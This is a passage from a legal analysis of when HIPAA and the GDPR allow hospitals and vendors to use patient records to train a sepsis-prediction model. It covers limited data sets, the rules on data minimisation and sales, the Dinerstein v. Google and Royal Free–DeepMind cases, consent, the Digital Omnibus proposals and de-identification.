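A similar permission covers research on the dead. The researcher must state that she wants only dead patients' PHI and that the research requires it. The hospital may ask for proof of death. The sepsis team could use this permission to study fatal cases, but a model trained only on those records would lack data on survivors for comparison.

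### Limited data sets

To make a limited data set, a hospital must remove sixteen kinds of direct identifiers, including names, street addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. It must remove these identifiers for the patient and the patient's relatives, household members and employers, including any in nurses' notes.

The data can keep towns, postcodes, ages and exact dates, including dates of birth, admission and death. The exact dates make this route attractive for the sepsis study, because the model has to learn what happens in the hours before a patient deteriorates. The hospital can replace the record number with a code so engineers can still link a patient's test results to her prescriptions.

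A hospital may disclose a limited data set for research, public health or health care operations, without authorisation or a board's waiver. It does need a data use agreement. Under § 164.514(e), which the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) prints with the rest of the Privacy Rule, the agreement must set out the permitted uses and who may use or receive the data. The recipient must promise to:

- use and disclose the data only as the agreement or the law allows;
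- protect the data with appropriate safeguards;
- report any use or disclosure that the agreement does not allow;
- hold its agents to the same restrictions;
- refrain from identifying or contacting the patients.

A limited data set is still PHI, so the hospital must protect it under HIPAA. However, HIPAA may not directly bind a company that receives the data for its own research. If the company breaks the data use agreement, the hospital must try to stop the violation. If that fails, it must stop sending data and report the company to HHS. Patients' protection therefore depends largely on how closely the hospital supervises the company, and the hospital may depend on that company for software.

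### The minimum necessary rule

Most of these routes are subject to the minimum necessary rule, which requires a covered entity or business associate to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what is needed for its purpose. The rule applies to operations, research under a waiver and limited data sets, but not to disclosures to a provider for treatment or uses that a patient has authorised. Where it applies, a hospital may use or disclose a whole medical record only if it can specifically justify needing all of it.

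Machine-learning engineers often ask for every patient data field, which conflicts with HIPAA's minimum necessary rule. They do so because they cannot tell in advance which fields will help, and software sometimes finds useful patterns that no doctor suspected. But the rule would exclude almost nothing if it allowed every field that might help. According to Bricker, HHS's commentary describes a standard of reasonable effort and expense. One factor HHS listed was how many more people would gain access to the PHI.

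A pilot can supply evidence of which fields the model needs. Suppose that the record system has 2,000 fields per patient. The team could train on all of them for 20,000 patients, then remove groups of fields in turn and measure how much accuracy falls each time. If the model is as accurate with 300 fields as with 2,000, the team needs only those 300 for the remaining 380,000 patients. It would then extract about 154 million values in total instead of 800 million, roughly 80% fewer. The team would still have to justify the pilot, and should leave out fields with no plausible link to sepsis, such as telephone numbers and religious affiliation.

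Removing some fields from the training data helps with legal compliance and also improves the model. For example, staff may add a billing code for sepsis after the patient goes home. A model trained on that code would look very accurate in testing but fail on patients still in the hospital, because their records would not contain the code yet.

Free text is harder to filter, because one note can contain both the first sign of infection and an account of the patient's divorce. The group could use software inside the hospital to extract temperatures and symptoms, and send only those to the company. If the model needs whole notes, the group should record why. Almost any use of therapists' separate notes on counselling sessions requires the patient's authorisation, so the group should exclude them from the start.

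HHS explains in *Research Uses and Disclosures* that, for research with a waiver, the hospital may reasonably rely on the board's documentation that the requested PHI is the minimum necessary. In an operations project, no board examines the list of fields, so the hospital has to determine which ones are necessary itself. It also has to limit which employees can use the data. For example, an annotator who marks the hour of onset in 500 charts does not need access to the other 399,500.

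### What a vendor may do with a client's records

A business associate may use PHI only as its contract or the law allows. It generally may not do anything with the data that its client could not lawfully do. The two exceptions, which Bricker Graydon reproduces, apply only if the contract includes them.

HIPAA permits data aggregation, which means combining protected health information from several clients for analyses related to those clients' health care operations. A company that serves five hospital groups could use it to compare their sepsis death rates. It could arguably also train a shared model for the five groups to use on their own wards. The argument becomes weaker if the company then sells the model to a sixth group, because that sale has little to do with the operations of the five that supplied the data.

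The other exception covers the business associate's own "proper management and administration". The regulation does not define this phrase, and vendors benefit from reading it broadly. A software company can argue that maintaining and improving its product is an ordinary part of managing its business, that it cannot correct errors without studying real cases, and that its clients benefit from the next version.

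The contrary argument is that the phrase covers only tasks such as accounting, security and legal compliance. If it also covered product development, a vendor could use a client's PHI for nearly any commercial purpose, and the general limit on vendors would restrict very little. HHS's *Business Associates* supports this narrower reading. It explains that a covered entity may give a business associate PHI to help with the entity's own health care functions, "not for the business associate's independent use or purposes", except as needed for proper management and administration.

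The narrower reading is more convincing, but HIPAA does not draw an exact line between maintenance and development. The likely results for the sepsis company are:

| What the company does with the group's PHI | Likely position under HIPAA |
|---|---|
| Trains a model for the group's own wards | Permitted if the contract covers it |
| Investigates why the group's version missed a case | Permitted as part of the service |
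| Trains a shared model for several clients' operations | Arguable as data aggregation, if every contract allows it |
| Trains the next version of its general product | Disputed, and risky even if the contract allows it |
| Trains an unrelated product, such as an insurance-pricing tool | Not permitted without another route, such as patients' authorisation |
| De-identifies the records and keeps the result | Permitted only if the contract allows it to de-identify them |

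If the contract does not address the matter, the company cannot use identifiable records to improve its product under either reading, because the management exception depends on the contract. HHS can also penalise a business associate directly for a use the contract does not allow.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires the contract to state what the business associate may and must do with the PHI. The business associate must also agree to follow the Security Rule, report breaches and other unauthorised uses, impose the same restrictions on subcontractors, help the group answer patients' requests, and make its relevant records available to HHS. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the PHI if feasible. If not, it must continue to protect the data and use them only for the purposes that prevent their return.

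These clauses predate modern machine learning and leave important questions open. The group's contract should therefore state whether the company may keep the model's parameters, whether it may use logs from the live system for further training, and whether "PHI" includes checkpoints and embeddings. A clause that lets the vendor use data "to improve its services" should name the services and specify whether the data is identifiable or de-identified.

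### When payment becomes a sale

A covered entity or business associate may not sell PHI unless each patient has authorised the sale on a form that discloses the payment. The ban appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.502* (2017). A sale is any disclosure of PHI for which the organisation directly or indirectly receives remuneration from or on behalf of the recipient in exchange for the PHI. A disclosure can count as a sale even if the organisation retains ownership of the records.

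For research, the hospital may charge a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the data. If the group spends $60,000 on staff time and computing to prepare the sepsis records, it can charge the company $60,000. Charging $1 per patient would bring in $400,000, including $340,000 in profit, and would count as a sale even if a board had waived authorisation for the research itself.

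Payment does not have to be in cash. HIPAA's marketing rules refer to "financial remuneration", while the ban on sales refers simply to remuneration, which HHS reads as including benefits in kind. Several common arrangements therefore need care:

- **Equity:** Shares in the company, received in exchange for PHI, are remuneration. If their value exceeds the cost of preparing the data, the research exception does not apply.
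- **Free software:** A licence to use the finished model is also a benefit. The group needs to show that the company gives it for some other reason, such as the group's clinical work on the project.
- **A discount:** If the company reduces its price by 40% because the contract lets it use the PHI for its own products, the group has in effect received payment for the data.

A grant to carry out a study is different because the sponsor pays for the work, and HHS regards any PHI the sponsor receives as a by-product. The ban also does not prevent the group from paying the company for its services as a business associate. The ban covers limited data sets, because they are PHI, but not de-identified data, so hospitals have a strong commercial reason to de-identify records before they negotiate a price.

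### *Dinerstein v. Google*

*Dinerstein v. Google*, one of the best-known lawsuits over patient records and machine learning, arose from a project much like the sepsis study. In 2017 the University of Chicago, its medical centre and Google formed a partnership to predict medical events and reduce readmissions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the university gave Google the records of all adult patients treated at its hospital from January 2010 to June 2016. The university described the records as de-identified, but they still included dates of service and free-text notes. Records with exact dates fail one of HIPAA's two de-identification tests, though a limited data set may contain such dates.

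Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023) explains that the agreement restricted Google to specified research and prohibited it from trying to identify patients. Matt Dinerstein, who had been an inpatient in June 2015, sued on behalf of all the patients. He argued that Google could identify people by combining the dates with what it already knew about them, such as their phones' locations. He also argued that the university had been paid for the records, because it received a perpetual licence to use the resulting models.

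HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so Dinerstein relied on Illinois law. He accused the university of breaking the confidentiality promises in its privacy notice and admission forms. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), his claims included breach of contract, consumer fraud, unjust enrichment, interference with contract and intrusion upon seclusion (a form of invasion of privacy).

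The district court dismissed the case in 2020. It accepted that Dinerstein had standing, meaning a sufficient personal injury to sue in federal court, but found that he had not stated a valid claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) called the decision mixed and saw it as part of a series of rulings on standing that favoured privacy plaintiffs.

On 11 July 2023 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, that Dinerstein did not have standing after all. He had not alleged that Google had identified him or tried to, and the court considered the risk that it might do so too speculative. The court held that a broken promise does not give a plaintiff standing without concrete harm. It therefore did not decide whether the university had kept its promises or whether a software licence can turn the disclosure of records into a sale, and its ruling does not establish that the project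 complied with HIPAA.

### How much say patients have

Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) called the Seventh Circuit's decision "a major win for privacy compliance officers". Hospitals that share data under careful agreements face less risk of a class action if nobody has identified a patient. Supporters of HIPAA's approach can also point to the research it makes possible. A sepsis model trained only on people who returned a consent form could perform worse for future patients who are very ill, are poor or have moved house.

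Patients have little control over whether their records are used. In an operations project, the hospital does not need their permission, and it does not have to tell them about the model beyond the general description in its privacy notice. Patients may ask the hospital not to use their records for operations, but the hospital can usually refuse. If a board waives authorisation, patients have no right to take part in the decision or appeal it. If they later suspect a violation, they can complain to OCR, which closes most complaints without a penalty.

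*Is Modern Standing Doctrine Just Calvinball?* (Crisham, 2024) criticises the standing rules that ended Dinerstein's case, comparing them to a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. Dinerstein had alleged that a hospital made him a written promise and broke it for its own benefit, which is an ordinary contract dispute. Requiring plaintiffs to show further harm is particularly hard on patients, who can rarely find out what a company has done with their records.

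The case for using records without consent is strongest when a board has examined the project and recorded its reasons. It is weaker when the project is treated as health care operations, because the hospital alone decides whether the project is research and how much data it needs. HIPAA does not prevent a hospital from telling patients about such a project and letting them opt out, and the model would lose little accuracy if few did.

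### The November 2026 amendments

On 19 November 2026, HHS published a final rule amending the Privacy Rule. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Department of Health and Human Services*. Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*).

The amendments do not appear to change the ways patient records can enter a training set. Hellman's account of the rule lists no changes to authorisation for research, board waivers, preparatory reviews, limited data sets or the ban on sales. HHS amended the definition of health care operations only to clarify that it includes coordinating care for individual patients as well as for groups, which does not change the distinction between quality improvement and research. Disclosures to social services agencies for such coordination remain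 subject to the minimum necessary rule.

The sepsis group may still have to revise its contract with the company. If the contract complied with HIPAA before 19 November 2026 and the parties do not renew or modify it between 19 January and 19 July 2027, they can leave it unchanged until they next renew or modify it or until 18 January 2028, whichever comes first.

The largest changes concern patients' access to their own records. Hospitals will have 15 days to answer a request instead of 30, and can extend this once by 30 days. They must also send electronic records to a patient's chosen health app for free if they can readily do so. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule defines these apps as ones that covered entities and business associates do not manage. As more patients use such apps, developers may be able to assemble large training sets without using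 any of HIPAA's routes, subject to other privacy laws.

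## When the GDPR allows patient records to be used for training

A hospital that wants to train a model on patient records must meet four separate GDPR requirements. A project with an excellent research purpose is still unlawful if it fails to meet even one of them.

| Requirement | Provision | What the sepsis group has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible purpose | Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) | Training is research, or is close enough to the care for which it collected the records |
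| Legal basis | Article 6 | One of six grounds applies, such as consent, a public task or a legitimate interest |
| Exception for health data | Article 9(2) | Patients have explicitly consented, or another exception applies, often one that depends on national law |
| Safeguards for research | Article 89 | The project uses no more identifying data than it needs, and protects patients in other suitable ways |

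The fullest guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The board first announced them in 2021, according to DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026), and adopted a draft on 15 April 2026. The public consultation closed on 25 June (Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026)), and the guidelines still appeared to be in draft in early December.

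### A compatible purpose

Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation may use personal data only for the purposes it collected them for or for compatible ones. Scientific research is presumed compatible with the original purpose as long as the Article 89 safeguards are in place. The EDPB concludes that neither the hospital group nor the company has to test compatibility if the group gives the company records for the company's own research.

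Other new purposes must pass the test in Article 6(4), unless patients have consented or a law that protects certain public interests permits the use. The organisation has to consider at least:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, including whether they concern health;
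- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

A hospital that uses last winter's admissions to plan next winter's staffing should pass the test easily. The company would find it much harder to pass if it wanted the records only to build a product for sale abroad. The old and new purposes both concern sepsis, and pseudonymisation would reduce the risk. But the information concerns patients' health, they gave it to their doctors in confidence, and few would expect a software company to profit from it.

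### A legal basis

Lawyers disagree about whether compatible research needs its own legal basis. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory text before the articles, compatible further use requires no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. The EDPB accepts that a controller can often rely on its original basis, but only after checking that it suits the new use. It expects the original basis to be unsuitable mainly where it was consent or a legal obligation, because research may go beyond what the person agreed to or the law required.

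TMF (2026), a German association that advises medical research networks on data protection, argues that the recital is clear and that the board's draft obscures it. The draft does not explain how to check the original legal basis, or whether "the same legal basis" means the original assessment or a new one of the same type. TMF suspects that the authorities disagreed and wrote a compromise, and would prefer that they admit this.

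TMF is right that the draft is hard to apply. However, recitals guide interpretation and cannot override the articles, and Article 5 lists lawfulness and purpose limitation as separate duties. A cautious hospital will therefore identify a legal basis for the research itself. This adds little work, because the hospital has to look for an Article 9 exception anyway.

For a public hospital, the natural basis is Article 6(1)(e), a task in the public interest that EU or national law assigns to it. Private organisations can use this basis too if the law covers their activities. A company will more often rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which public authorities may not use for their official tasks. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, which became final on 10 November, set three conditions:

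1. The controller or a third party pursues a lawful, clearly defined and current interest. Developing an earlier warning of sepsis would qualify.
2. The controller needs the personal data for that interest. If anonymous data or a smaller dataset would work as well, the company must use them.
3. The patients' interests and rights do not outweigh that interest. The company has to consider what they would reasonably expect and how the project could affect them.

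The company must document this assessment before it starts. The draft research guidelines give genuine research considerable weight in the third step, whether or not it is commercial. But measures the GDPR already requires, such as an impact assessment, do not count as extra protection for patients.

### An exception for health data

Legitimate interest is a legal basis under Article 6, but it is not one of the ten exceptions in Article 9, so a company could meet all three conditions above and still have no right to use patient records. The Spanish data protection authority accepts legitimate interest for research, including commercial research (apd.cat's *Europe sets after six years how to reuse health data in research*), but a company using health data in Spain also needs an Article 9 exception.

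The exceptions most likely to help a training project are:

- **Explicit consent, Article 9(2)(a):** The patient agrees to the use for one or more specified purposes.
- **Health care and its management, Article 9(2)(h):** Staff bound by professional secrecy use the data for diagnosis, treatment or the management of health services, under a law or a contract with a health professional. This covers running the finished sepsis alert but does not mention research.
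- **Public health, Article 9(2)(i):** A law permits the use for a public interest such as high standards of quality and safety in health care.
- **Research, Article 9(2)(j):** A law permits the use for research or statistics, is proportionate and protects patients' rights.

Patients' own social media posts may fall under a further exception, for data they have manifestly made public, but hospital records almost never will.

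The exceptions for public health and research apply only if EU or national legislation provides for them. Article 9(4) also lets each member state add conditions for health and genetic data, so the same project can be lawful in one and unlawful in another. The EU's new permit system for health data will provide a common route, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from March 2029.

### The six signs of scientific research

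Whether training counts as research matters because research gets the presumption of compatibility and its own exception. The GDPR does not define research, but its recitals include technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB proposes six factors for deciding whether a project qualifies. A project that meets all six is presumably research. Otherwise, those running it must justify calling it research, and their case is stronger the more factors it meets.

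One of the board's examples is an invented start-up, GSPM AI, which wants to study bias in generative AI. It applies to a foundation that funds only projects with established methods, ethical review and public results. It sets up a joint group with a university, whose ethics committee reviews the plan, and the two publish a peer-reviewed paper. The board concludes that the project is research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer's analysis of its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not qualify as research.

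The sepsis project could resemble either of these:

| Factor | Project with a university | The company's product project |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical approach | A research plan sets out which early signs the team will test, and how | Engineers try different models until one is accurate enough to sell |
| Ethical standards | An independent ethics board reviews the plan | The company's lawyers review the contract |
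| Verifiable and transparent results | The team publishes its methods and results, including failures | The results stay inside the company |
| Independence | Qualified researchers choose the questions and may publish bad news | Product managers set the target and control what comes out |
| Aim | To improve general knowledge about sepsis, and perhaps also to sell a product | To sell a product |
| Scientific contribution | Tests at other hospitals show whether the signs hold for different patients | Possibly a new use of known methods, but nobody outside can judge |

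The university project should qualify. The company's project might contribute something new, and its engineers may work very carefully, but most of the other factors count against it, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

A company might try to obtain research status for a project by adding a professor and a short paper, without changing how it runs the project. The independence factor is the best protection against this. If the contract lets the company veto publication, or the company chose the model before the professor joined, the partnership is weak evidence that the project is research.

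The board also counts preparatory work, such as extracting, filtering and labelling data for a research project, as research, so the annotators who mark the hour of onset would be working for research purposes too. Later uses of the data do not automatically count as research. If the company later wants to use the same records for another purpose, it has to test compatibility and find a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for that use.

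### Broad and dynamic consent

If no law permits the research, the usual alternative is explicit consent. A hospital often cannot describe a future study when it treats a patient, so the EDPB accepts broad consent to a defined area of research, such as oncology. Consent to "scientific research" in general is not enough. The hospital also has to make up for the missing detail, for example by having an independent body review each new project, publishing information about the project or limiting how long the consent lasts.

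Under dynamic consent, the organisation asks people for consent again for each new project or stage, once it knows the purpose. This gives them more control and suits long studies in which researchers stay in touch with participants. A hospital can combine broad and dynamic consent by asking for broad consent first and going back to the patient if a study falls outside it.

In the board's example, a network of university hospitals collects data for five years under each broad consent. It may use those data in research for a longer, fixed period, but after the five years it has to ask a returning patient again before adding new data. An ethics committee approves every study, and patients can subscribe to a newsletter about the studies. TMF recognises the consent model of Germany's Medical Informatics Initiative, which it helped to develop, but complains that the board limits the consent to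 "medical disciplines" without defining them.

Consent works poorly for a sepsis study. Many patients with severe sepsis are confused or sedated, and the board advises against relying on consent from people whose condition severely affects their capacity to give it. Excluding these patients would remove the cases the model most needs. National law may let a relative or guardian decide instead. A mailing to the 400,000 past patients would also get a low response rate, a problem that leads American review boards to waive authorisation.

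A patient may withdraw consent at any time. The researchers' earlier use of her data remains lawful, but they must stop using the data and delete or anonymise it, unless they have another legal basis for keeping it.

### Germany and France compared

Countries have used their freedom under Article 9 in different ways. The EDPB lists research provisions from several, including Germany, France, Italy and Denmark, but says it has not reviewed them. The privacy think tank CIPL (2026) complains of "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation".

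Germany's Health Data Use Act has applied since March 2024. Section 6 allows a health care institution to reuse its patients' treatment records without their consent for quality assurance and patient safety, medical research and statistics. The institution must pseudonymise the data, and anonymise them as soon as the purpose allows. It generally may not pass the data to third parties, though publicly funded networks of institutions can share data if the data protection authority agrees.

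France relies more on standard procedures. Its data protection authority, the CNIL, publishes "reference methodologies" that set conditions for common types of health research. An organisation that meets every condition files a single declaration and can start without individual approval. The methodology called MR-004, adopted in 2018, covers studies in the public interest that reuse existing data. A project that does not meet a methodology's conditions needs the CNIL's authorisation, after an expert committee gives its opinion. Care teams that study their own patients' records purely for their own use need neither a declaration nor authorisation.

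| Question | Germany, section 6 | France, MR-004 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use this route? | The institution that treated the patients, and approved public networks | Public or private organisations that declare compliance |
| Do patients have to consent? | No | No, but they can object |
| Does an authority approve the project? | Only for shared use in a network | No, if the project meets every condition |
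| How identifiable are the data? | Pseudonymised, then anonymised when possible | Coded |
| Can a company do its own study? | Not under this section | Yes, if the study is in the public interest and meets the conditions |

In Germany, the sepsis group could train the model itself. It could probably also hire the company to do so as its processor, because the GDPR does not count a processor as a third party. If the company wanted the records for its own study, it would need another route, such as consent or the general research exception in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. That exception applies only if the company's interest in the research substantially outweighs the patients' interest in preventing it. In France, the company could be the controller of a qualifying study from the start, but it would need more paperwork.

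The German approach is simple for hospitals and keeps records close to where they were collected. The French approach is more open to companies and gives them a detailed checklist that the authority can enforce. Neither helps much with a study that spans both countries, because the researchers have to meet each country's conditions.

### Data minimisation and other safeguards

Article 89 requires researchers to use anonymous data if they can reach their goal with such data. Otherwise, they should use pseudonymised data. The EDPB would permit data that directly identify patients only where strictly necessary. The sepsis team will probably need pseudonymised records because it has to follow each patient through time, but the engineers don't need names.

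Minimisation also limits which fields and how many patients' records the team uses. The pilot described for HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, which tests how much accuracy the model loses without certain fields, would be good evidence here too. The team should run a similar test on the number of patients. If accuracy stops improving at 150,000 patients, the group would struggle to justify using the other 250,000, unless those patients include rare cases that the model would otherwise miss.

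Other safeguards depend on the project and include independent oversight, contracts that forbid recipients from re-identifying patients, role-based access, and analysis in a secure processing environment. A hospital can also promise not to use research findings to make decisions about individual participants, or give every patient an unconditional right to opt out.

### The impact assessment

The sepsis project uses health data on a large scale, so the group must complete an Article 35 impact assessment before it starts. The hospital's data protection officer must advise on it, and the hospital should ask patients or their representatives for their views where appropriate. The assessment has four required parts:

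1. **A description of the processing and its purposes.** The group lists every copy of the data from the first export to the logs of the live system, with who can read each one.
2. **An assessment of necessity and proportionality.** It explains why the model needs these fields, this many patients and records in this form.
3. **An assessment of the risks to people.** An outsider might steal the charts, or a colleague might recognise a patient from an unusual combination of illnesses. Outside privacy, the model could miss sepsis more often in a group with few patients in the training data.
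4. **Measures against those risks.** The group matches each risk with a measure, such as separate decryption rights for theft, and tests accuracy for each group of patients before deployment.

The EDPB asks researchers to consider discrimination, stigma and effects on patients' families as well as loss of confidentiality. For instance, a genetic result reveals information about the patient's close relatives.

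If a high risk remains after these measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before processing starts. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this period by six weeks. The group should update the assessment when the project changes, for example when the company asks to add free-text notes or keep logs for the next version.

### What patients must be told

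A hospital that decides to use its own patients' records for research has to tell them in advance. Under Article 13(3), the hospital must state the new purpose, and the EDPB wants patients to have enough time to consider it and object. Article 13 has no exemption for cases where informing patients would take disproportionate effort.

Article 14, which applies to an organisation that received the records from someone else, does contain an exemption from notifying patients individually. The board gives examples of when it might apply: a very large dataset with many outdated addresses, contact details that researchers cannot reasonably find, or data more than ten years old. The organisation should still inform the public, for example through a website, posters in hospitals or patient associations. The sepsis company might be able to rely on this exemption, but the hospital group might not, because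 it has addresses for most of its patients. The practical solution is for the group to send one notice that covers both organisations.

The board also tells researchers not to knowingly delete contact details if they expect to use the data again. TMF objects strongly, arguing that future research is nearly always possible, so hospitals following this advice would never delete contact details, even though Article 89 requires them to make data less identifiable. It also cites Article 11, under which a controller need not keep or obtain identifying information just to comply with the GDPR. It proposes that university hospitals inform patients about likely research when they first collect the data and publish updates afterwards.

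TMF's proposal is sensible for new patients, provided the first notice describes the research in some detail. It is less useful for patients whom the hospital treated before it planned any such project. For them, the hospital could keep the addresses and send the notices itself, so that the research team never receives the addresses.

### Storage, erasure and objection

A hospital may keep data for research after the purpose for which it collected them has ended, but it cannot keep everything in case it becomes useful. The EDPB expects the hospital to name at least an area of research, explain how it foresees using the data, and regularly review whether it still needs them. "Future AI projects" would be too vague, but "future sepsis research" might be specific enough.

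Patients can ask for their data to be erased in certain cases, such as after withdrawing consent. Article 17(3)(d) allows researchers to refuse if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The board reads this exception narrowly. Erasing one patient's data could ruin a study of 12 people with a rare disease but would hardly ever harm the sepsis study, which has 400,000 patients.

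TMF raises the harder case of published research, where good scientific practice requires researchers to keep the underlying data unchanged for ten years so that others can check the results. If the hospital deletes even one record, nobody can reproduce the result from exactly the same dataset. The board recognises reproducibility as a reason to keep data after a project ends, so its final guidelines could reasonably let researchers keep a locked archive for checking results while removing the patient's record from any new training set. It is a separate question whether erasure must also extend to a model already trained on her record.

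The right to object applies if the legal basis is a public task or a legitimate interest. Patients must give reasons related to their own situation, though the board warns controllers not to reject a request just because it is brief. For example, a woman with a rare disease might fear that researchers could recognise her, or a man's former wife might work on the project. A controller can refuse if it needs the data for a research task in the public interest, but that need is difficult to show for one patient among 400,000, so accepting every objection would often be simpler.

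### The Royal Free and DeepMind

A British case from before the GDPR shows how a health project can fail several of these requirements at once. In 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service trust in London, gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. Streams applied a standard formula to blood tests and did not use machine learning, but the legal problem would have been the same if it had.

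The trust regarded the transfer as part of patients' direct care, for which it could assume their consent. In July 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner concluded that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. Patients would not reasonably have expected this use, the trust had not told them enough about it, and it had not shown that testing the app required so many records. Most of the patients were not receiving treatment for a kidney injury when DeepMind tested the app on their data.

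The commissioner did not impose a fine. The trust promised to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and commission an independent audit. A patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the whole group. The English courts rejected the claim in 2023 and again in 2024 because the patient could not show that every member had a viable case, so the lawsuit gave patients no remedy, as in *Dinerstein*.

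The test of Streams was not part of the care of the 1.6 million people whose records it used, even though Streams was meant to help patients and doctors at the Royal Free later used it. A European hospital would face the same difficulty today if it relied on the treatment exception in Article 9(2)(h) to train a model.

### The Digital Omnibus and AI training

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add two provisions on AI to the GDPR. A new Article 88c would confirm that organisations can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems, unless a law requires consent or people's interests outweigh the organisation's. The Commission's draft also included an unconditional right to object. A new Article 9(2)(k) would allow some special-category data to remain in AI training data and models, provided the developer tried to avoid collecting them.

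In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor favoured Article 88c provided it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). The EDPB later recalled that they had also warned against confusing a compatible purpose with a lawful one.

The member states took longer to agree. In April, a Council draft explicitly opposed Article 88c (Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*), and the June draft still left it out. The negotiating mandate of 21 October brought it back as Article 88bis. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate as a whole.

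*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Council's version. Developers could rely on legitimate interest without consent, but would still have to weigh it against people's interests. Safeguards and the ordinary right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Training data could contain health data only incidentally and as a residue, and developers could not collect health data deliberately. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if this was not technically possible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

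In *AI* (2026), the privacy organisation noyb argues instead that the text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful and let companies use decades of chats and social media posts with almost no limits. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". noyb also says the safeguards merely repeat duties that the GDPR already imposes.

Cornelißen's reading is more convincing on the legal point, because weighing the two sides' interests is part of Article 6(1)(f), which the new article refers to. noyb has a stronger practical argument, because the company does the weighing itself and people who don't know that it holds their data are unlikely to challenge the result. The right to object also becomes largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out.

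Supporters want a clearer, EU-wide rule. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but face disputes over whether they can. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, promised simpler rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the June draft for moving much of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance, which do not bind organisations as an article would.

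For a dataset made of health records, the AI provisions would change little:

| What the sepsis project needs | What the Council's text would do |
|---|---|
| A compatible purpose | The AI provisions would not supply one |
| A legal basis | Confirm that the company can use legitimate interest, if it passes the balancing test |
| An exception for the patients' health data | Nothing, because the group collects these data deliberately |
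| An exception for stray details in notes, such as a patient's religion | Possibly permit what remains after the group has tried to remove them |
| Safeguards | Repeat existing duties |

A developer that found health data in its training set would have to remove it, which for the sepsis project would mean deleting the whole dataset. The exception suits a company that trains a language model on web pages and unintentionally includes someone's post about her diabetes. Chatbot logs fall between these cases, because a company that keeps millions of conversations may not be looking for health data but knows that many users ask about their symptoms. If "incidental" covered those logs, the exception would be much broader than its wording suggests.

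Hospitals might gain more from another part of the Commission's proposal, a legal definition of scientific research. The Council's first draft appeared to drop the definition. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Parliament's position, expected in February 2027, could change any of this. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. A hospital group that plans to start training in early 2027 will have to follow the present GDPR and its own country's research law.

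## De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous data

A project can avoid many of these rules by removing enough identifying detail from its records. HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not apply to de-identified data, and the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the patient's name, usually remain personal data for whoever holds the key.

HIPAA and the GDPR use different tests for whether data identifies a person. Under HIPAA, data counts as de-identified if it meets a checklist or if an expert determines that it is de-identified. Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if no one could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. The sepsis records can therefore fall under one law but not the other.

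| Form of the sepsis records | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Charts with names | PHI | Personal data |
| Coded charts with exact dates | PHI, unless an expert finds the risk very small | Personal data for the hospital group; for others, it depends on what they can find out |
| Charts stripped according to HIPAA's checklist | De-identified | Often still personal data |
| Averages over thousands of patients | Not PHI | Usually anonymous |

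### Safe Harbor

HIPAA's checklist, known as Safe Harbor, appears in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. The hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, for the patient and also for the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

1. names
2. places smaller than a state, apart from the first three digits of most ZIP codes (American postcodes)
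3. dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89
4. telephone numbers
5. fax numbers
6. email addresses
7. social security numbers
8. medical record numbers
9. health plan numbers
10. account numbers
11. certificate and licence numbers
12. vehicle identifiers, including number plates
13. device identifiers and serial numbers
14. web addresses
15. internet protocol (IP) addresses
16. biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints
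17. full-face photographs and comparable images
18. any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Otherwise it must change them to 000. HHS lists 17 such prefixes from the 2000 census but tells hospitals not to rely on the list once newer figures exist.

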